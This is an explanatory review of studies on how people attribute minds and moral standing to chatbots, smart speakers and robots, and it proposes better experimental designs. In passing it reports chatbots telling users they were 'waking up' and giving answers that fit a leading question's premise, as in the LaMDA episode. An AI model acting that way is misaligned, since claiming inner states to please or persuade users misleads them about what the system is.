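Two studies compared a chatbot with a robot. In one, according to Ladak and colleagues, Scott and others (2023) showed online workers short videos of the language model GPT-3, Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner. The workers saw some degree of consciousness in all three. That they saw it even in a vacuum cleaner makes it less surprising that most Americans give ChatGPT more than the lowest possible rating.

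The conference poster *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) reports ratings from 529 people. They rated ChatGPT as more capable of thinking than robots, animals and infants, but not more capable than adults. They rated it lower on experience, the capacity to feel, than everything except robots. The robots' bodies therefore gave them no clear advantage over ChatGPT in perceived feeling.

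In the survey of 26 entities, however, people rated the humanoid robot Sophia as slightly more capable of feeling than ChatGPT, while the four-legged robot Spot did not differ clearly from ChatGPT. This is consistent with Stone's result if the participants there pictured robots in general, which include factory arms as well as humanoids like Sophia. Because chatbots can converse, people seem to credit them with about as much feeling as a robot, though perhaps not as much as a robot with a human face.

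Stone also gave participants news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, but the wording did not affect their ratings. In another experiment, 470 people watched brief videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion version attributed a broader range of mental capacities to the models. Perhaps a video makes companionship easier to imagine than a metaphor in a news story does.

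### Why the views of heavy users are hard to interpret

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often saw more consciousness in it. Pazhoohi similarly reports that people with more prior exposure to chatbots saw more mind in them. Colombatto and Fleming had expected frequent users to see less consciousness in ChatGPT, because they would have come to regard it as a tool.

Using a chatbot may lead people to see a mind in it. But people who already suspect that ChatGPT has feelings may also enjoy talking to it more and so do it more often. Colombatto says in the interview with McKenzie that she does not know which comes first.

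Some other trait, plausibly loneliness, could also lead people both to use chatbots and to see a mind in them. In Jacobs's thesis, lonelier people attributed more experience to language models, though not more agency, and the relationship depended on how much prior contact they had had with such models. Pazhoohi reports that people who more readily see human qualities in nonhuman things also saw more mind in chatbots.

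The problem is worse for companion chatbots, because people who find them unconvincing can stop using them. Suppose 100 people try a companion, and 20 think from the start that it can feel. A year later, 15 of those 20 still use it, but only 20 of the other 80 do. Even if nobody has changed their mind, a survey of the remaining 35 users would find that 43% think the companion can feel, compared with 20% of the original 100.

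Selection also makes it risky to compare devoted chatbot users with people who rate a robot in a survey. The chatbot users chose the product and kept using it, while the survey respondents may never have encountered a robot. If the chatbot users showed more moral concern, the cause could be differences between the two groups of people rather than the technology. More contact with AI doesn't always go with more concern either, since Prolific users talk to AI more than the general public does but care about it less.

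To find out how using a companion chatbot affects people's judgments of its moral standing, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to use one for several months and others to do something else, and question both groups before and after. They would also need to follow up with people who stopped using it. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* lists changes in the same people over time as a subject for future research.

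### Grief and the belief that someone wronged a chatbot

A company can change or remove a companion that users have become attached to. Replika's maker removed erotic role play from the app in February 2023, and some users mourned the companions they had known. Ho and colleagues' participants had talked to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in August 2025. After many users complained, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

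Such grief can be real without the mourner believing that anyone has wronged the chatbot. People also grieve when their childhood home burns down or when a television series with a beloved character ends. Users suffer a loss when a companion is gone, whether or not it ever felt anything. They may also believe that the company wronged its customers, rather than the chatbot, by taking away something they had paid for or confided in.

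Shen's test for the robot Momo, which required a reason that concerned Momo itself, would distinguish these reactions well. By that standard, a user who writes "I have nobody to talk to now" is describing their own loss, while one who writes that the model did not want to disappear is objecting for the model's sake. The number of signatures on a petition to bring back a model does not measure how many people object for the model's sake.

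Behaviour that looks like concern for a chatbot may not reflect what the person believes about it. A user might wish her Replika goodnight every evening and still say in a survey that it feels nothing. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* distinguishes automatic responses to a machine from deliberate beliefs about it, and notes that people can treat computers socially while acknowledging that the machines are not human. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that found the same pattern for beliefs and intentions, especially when a system produces language and responds to what people say.

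Some people who talk with a chatbot come to make explicit moral claims about it. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* recounts that in 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection, and lost his job over it. Lemoine wanted LaMDA protected for its own sake, though it had no body. His case shows that words alone can persuade even someone who knows the technology well, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

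Lemoine may also have helped to produce the evidence that convinced him. He told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if this was true. Chatbots' replies often fit the premise of a question, which can look like independent confirmation. People who already believe that a chatbot has feelings may therefore get more emotional replies than sceptics do, making it even harder to separate the effect of use from users' prior beliefs.

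Users can also be unsure whether a chatbot is conscious. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* describes dozens of messages from ChatGPT users early in 2025, asking whether the chatbot was conscious because it had been claiming that it was "waking up". They may have been undecided, but doubt can be enough for moral caution, as it was for the Scottish girl who worried about smart speakers.

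### Language models in speakers and robots

Many comparisons between voice assistants, robots and chatbots involve products that companies have since rebuilt. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa that uses large language models and can keep up a conversation. The Alexa that American children judged in 2020 mostly answered one request at a time. Robot makers use language models too. In March 2024, the company Figure showed a humanoid robot that used an OpenAI model to talk to a man while handing him an apple.

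These changes could narrow the small gap in moral standing that adults saw between ChatGPT and the voice assistants. If they ranked ChatGPT higher because it converses better, a voice assistant that converses equally well should rank about as high. If ChatGPT still ranks higher, that may be because people think of Alexa as a device for setting timers and playing music.

A language model raises the perceived moral standing of a humanoid robot more than that of a smart speaker, because the robot can combine fluent talk about feelings with a face and gestures. Going by the conjoint estimates, this could close the gap between an unemotional humanoid robot and a sociable chatbot.

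Researchers can now run a chatbot, a speaker and a humanoid robot on the same language model, giving them the same conversational ability and personality. This also makes it easier to test how a body affects people's judgments, although participants would still find the robot more novel and assume that it costs more.

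## Whether harm means the same for a robot and for a program

People might say it is worse to harm a humanoid robot than a smart speaker or a chatbot, even if all three ran on the same language model. They might care more about the robot, but they might also be imagining different harms, such as smashing the robot with a hammer and insulting the chatbot. They would then be comparing the acts as well as the machines. Some may be thinking of the owner, and others may be unsure what "the chatbot" refers to.

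### What people imagine when they read "harm"

For each of the 26 entities in their survey, Ladak and colleagues asked: "How morally wrong would it be for someone to harm this entity?" It is easy to imagine someone harming Sophia by punching it or cutting a cable, but respondents have to come up with their own idea of what harming ChatGPT would involve. They could think of an insult, of a company changing how the program behaves, or of someone deleting it. They could also think of nothing and choose a low number because the question makes no sense to them.

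Some made-up figures show how this could produce a gap. Suppose people apply the same ratings to both machines, on a scale from 0 to 100: 40 for smashing, 20 for deleting and 10 for insulting. If 70% imagine someone smashing Sophia and 30% imagine an insult, Sophia's average is 31. If half imagine someone deleting ChatGPT and half imagine an insult, ChatGPT's average is 15. Sophia leads by 16 points, although nobody thinks any act is worse when the target is a robot.

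People tend to think of physical attacks when the machine has a body. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, had 442 US adults watch a video of a robot called Ray and write short stories about how a person might treat it. Ray was a human-like robot, a six-legged, spider-like robot, or a stationary machine with one eye. The instructions for stories about harm mentioned Ray's physical, mental and emotional well-being, so they did not prompt people to write about violence in particular. Physical attacks still came up 131 times, compared with 54 times for verbal attacks and 51 times for treating Ray as a mere object.

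The physical attacks included kicking Ray and throwing it into a fire. In the verbal attacks, people mocked it with names like "can opener". Some respondents who wrote about corrupting Ray mentioned hacking, which someone could also do to a chatbot. But physical attacks, the most common kind of harm in these stories, require a body.

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies*, returned to these stories to examine whether a robot's shape affects its perceived moral standing. The comparison cannot be extended to chatbots because every version of Ray, the robot in the stories, had a body.

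A researcher can avoid the problem by showing the act. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people videos of someone abusing either a human or a robot. According to the Sentience Institute's *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities Appendix*, viewers' ratings of how morally acceptable the abuse was did not differ significantly between the two victims. This is surprising because people usually rank machines far below humans. Perhaps seeing the act led viewers to judge the attacker's character more than the victim's moral standing.

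Ladak and colleagues' survey did not specify the harmful act, but differences in what people imagined are unlikely to explain the whole ranking. The second question in the measure, about moral concern, does not mention harm, and answers to the two questions were closely related (a reliability of 0.88, where 1 is the maximum). It is also hard to explain this way why Roomba scored below all three chatbots, since anyone can imagine kicking a robot vacuum cleaner. However, Sophia scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT, and a modest difference in what people imagined could account for much of that gap.

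### Broken sensors and hurt feelings

People can object to the same act for different reasons. When Flanagan and colleagues asked children about yelling at household technology, two 10-year-olds said it was not okay. According to the Duke Institute for Brain Sciences, one explained that "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly", and the other that "the robot will actually feel really sad".

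The first child was worried about damage, which matters mostly to the device's owner. Only the second objected for the machine's own sake. The study's scale doesn't distinguish between the two answers. Flanagan herself asks whether children object because hitting the machine is morally wrong or because it belongs to someone and might break.

Reinecke and colleagues have the same difficulty with their question about whether it was "okay" to push or insult the robot Drew. They meant to ask whether Drew matters for its own sake (intrinsic value), but children may have answered based on whether Drew matters because of its connection to something else (extrinsic value), such as a child's enjoyment of playing with it.

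The child who worried about the microphone shows that even a question about insults can raise concern about damage, although words don't normally break anything. A typed insult to a text chatbot doesn't involve a microphone. Concern for property could therefore make children more protective of a speaker than of a chatbot, even if they thought both had the same feelings, or none.

Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their two questions cannot fully separate concern for an AI from concern about the loss to its owner. They report that, based on a supplementary analysis, property is unlikely to explain their findings. The article does not describe this analysis, so readers cannot tell which form of the property explanation it counts against. Ladak and colleagues still recommend that future studies measure concern for owners and developers separately.

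A rough check against the published ratings shows that price cannot explain the order of the AIs as a whole. If people had mainly been thinking about the cost of repairs, the Tesla should have outscored the robot puppy Jennie, but it scored lower. Roomba costs much more than a typical hard drive, yet its moral standing did not differ clearly from a hard drive's. The chatbots scored higher than Roomba, although insulting a chatbot costs nobody anything.

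Property could still explain some of the individual gaps. The industrial robot Spot and the Tesla are both expensive, and both scored higher than ChatGPT even though people thought they were no more able to feel than ChatGPT was. An analysis that rules out property as the main explanation for 14 ratings would not necessarily rule it out for these two.

Concern for property may not always favour machines with bodies. Deleting one of many copies of a program costs its owner almost nothing, but destroying every copy of a large language model would cost the company that trained it a great deal of money. How much property affects a respondent's answer therefore depends on what they think was destroyed.

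### Which Alexa gets hurt

Someone who pushes over the humanoid robot Sophia has clearly done something to Sophia. Harm to a chatbot could mean harm to any of several things, most of which can continue to exist without the others.

| Target | How someone could harm it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The device | Smash the laptop | The chatbot, on any other device |
| One conversation | Delete the chat | The model and all its other conversations |
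| The character | Change a companion's personality | The model, and perhaps the companion's name and memories |
| The model | Delete every copy | Only records of what it wrote |

Two people could agree that harming ChatGPT is not very wrong while one is thinking of a deleted chat and the other of the whole model. Voice assistants are ambiguous in a similar way. In example pictures from Ladak and colleagues' survey, Alexa appears as a loudspeaker and Siri on a phone. Each participant saw one of three pictures of each entity, and the choice of picture made almost no difference to the results. But people who saw the same loudspeaker may still have disagreed about whether Alexa was the speaker or something it connects to.

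Children and adults may well disagree about this. Psychologists have long tested children's understanding of other minds with false-belief tasks. In the best-known one, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Dietz, Outa and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of AI Mind*, devised a version that works for smart speakers:

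1. A man called Scotty tells a listener named Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus", and Paisia plays it.
2. In another room, he tells a second Paisia that his favourite is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider", and this Paisia plays that song.
3. He returns to the first Paisia and asks for his favourite song. The video stops, and participants predict which song they will hear.

Some participants saw two women in the role of Paisia. Others saw two Google Home speakers, which differed in size, shape and colour but had the same voice. The researchers varied the order of the songs so that a preference for one song could not explain the results.

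The 57 adults reliably expected the first woman to play the first song, because nobody had told her about the change. With the speakers, they reliably expected the second song, as if both devices had access to the same information. Adults who had at least two speakers at home did not answer differently from the rest.

The 131 children, aged 3 to 8, did not make this distinction. By age five, they expected the speakers to keep separate beliefs, as people would. Among the oldest children, those with several speakers at home seemed to be starting to answer differently about the devices, but the evidence was inconclusive.

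Dietz and colleagues did not ask moral questions, but their results suggest that people of different ages could understand the same damage differently. Someone who believes each speaker has its own mind may think that smashing the one in the kitchen destroys the only Alexa that knows the family, while someone who believes all speakers draw on one source would think it breaks only the device and leaves Alexa unaffected. This might partly explain why children objected about equally to mistreating Alexa and the humanoid robot Nao, while adults gave Alexa less moral standing than Sophia.

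That explanation is incomplete, however, because things can share information without being one individual. Two colleagues who use the same online calendar both know about a meeting, but nobody thinks they share a mind. The adults may have understood only that the speakers used the same account. A direct test would be to ask people whether Alexa still exists after someone smashes one speaker, and whether that person has wronged Alexa.

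Adults' understanding of smart speakers may also mislead them about chatbots. What a user says in one conversation with a language model isn't necessarily available in another, so a person could reasonably see the two conversations as one target of harm or two. The same problem applies to a humanoid robot, because its owner could copy its software into a new body. But unlike a chatbot, a robot has a body that gives people an obvious individual to think about.

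### A questionnaire for social robots

Banks and Bowman developed a questionnaire that is more detailed than a single question about harm. *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots* (Banks and Bowman, 2023) reports the three studies that led to it. The questionnaire is based on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns. It has 18 statements, three for each of six concerns, and they all begin with "This robot should" (HRI Scale Database, *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)*, 2024).

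| Concern | Example of what the robot should have or receive |
|---|---|
| Care | People engage it in conversation |
| Fairness | People treat it as an equal |
| Authority | People obey it |
| Loyalty | It has a devoted protector |
| Purity | Someone protects it from violent or lewd media |
| Liberty | Someone frees it from others' control |

None of the statements mentions damage to a body or deletion, so a researcher could replace "robot" with "chatbot" without making people imagine a different act. This makes the questionnaire better suited to comparing the two than questions about hitting. Banks and Bowman also found that the six groups of statements remained coherent whether people judged a robot in principle or in a particular situation, so the questionnaire could be useful both in surveys and after a live encounter.

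It reveals much less about people's reasons. Someone may think people should obey a robot because it gives good directions, or admire it for its skills as they would a well-made watch. Someone may want a chatbot to take in only wholesome information because they worry about what it will say to children. People can hold any of these views without believing that anyone can wrong the machine.

A low score is also ambiguous. Few people think we should obey dogs or treat them as equals, but most believe kicking a dog wrongs it. A person who felt the same way about a robot would reject many of the statements and appear to grant it little moral standing. Someone might also oppose freeing an AI from human control because they think it is dangerous, even if they are sure it can suffer.

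The statements may also mean different things for different machines. Engaging a humanoid robot in conversation could be a kindness if it would otherwise be left standing in a corner, while conversation with ChatGPT is just normal use. The chatbot could therefore score higher on the statement about conversation even among people who thought the two machines mattered equally. Before comparing scores, researchers would need to check that people with the same level of moral concern answer each statement the same way for both machines. Banks and Bowman developed the questionnaire for social robots, so a good result with robots does not show that the statements work the same way for chatbots.

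People who have just watched a robot know what they are judging when asked about "this robot", but if asked about "this chatbot" they would still have to decide whether it means a conversation, a character or a model.

### A comparison with the same act, reason and target

A better experiment would give a humanoid robot, a smart speaker and a chatbot on a laptop the same language model, name and scripted conversation. Each participant would talk to one of them for ten minutes and tell it a few things about themselves. They would then see one of four things happen:

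- Someone insults the machine.
- Someone erases everything it remembers about the participant.
- Someone permanently deletes its software.
- Someone breaks the hardware, but the software survives and runs on a replacement.

People can do the same four acts to all three machines. If people showed more concern for the robot only when someone broke the hardware, its advantage in earlier studies could largely be due to the acts they imagined. If they also showed more concern for it after an insult or a deletion, the body would affect their judgments even when the act was the same.

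To keep property loss from affecting participants' judgments, the person who carries out the act should own the machine and have a free replacement waiting. The researcher would then ask participants whether anyone had been wronged, who and why. Shen's requirement that a reason concern the machine itself would exclude answers about cost. Whoever sorts the answers should not know which machine each participant met. Some people think owners may do what they like with their things, so ownership could lower concern, but it would do so for all three machines.

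Studies also need to specify what is being harmed. Researchers could tell half the participants that the system they talked to is the only copy with its memories, and the other half that an identical backup will replace it the next day. If the backup reduced concern for the chatbot but not for the robot, people would seem to regard the robot as an individual and the chatbot as replaceable.

Testing every combination of three machines, four acts and two descriptions would take 24 groups. With 50 people in each, the experiment would need 1,200 participants, which is a lot for live sessions. An online version with recorded conversations could cover all 24 groups, and a smaller live study could repeat only the insult and the deletion, for the robot and the chatbot. Both studies should also measure how much people think the machine can feel.

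Children would need a simpler version, because those under nine may not understand that a backup on another device can have the same memories. Before asking any moral questions, the experimenter could ask each child whether the new device will know their name.
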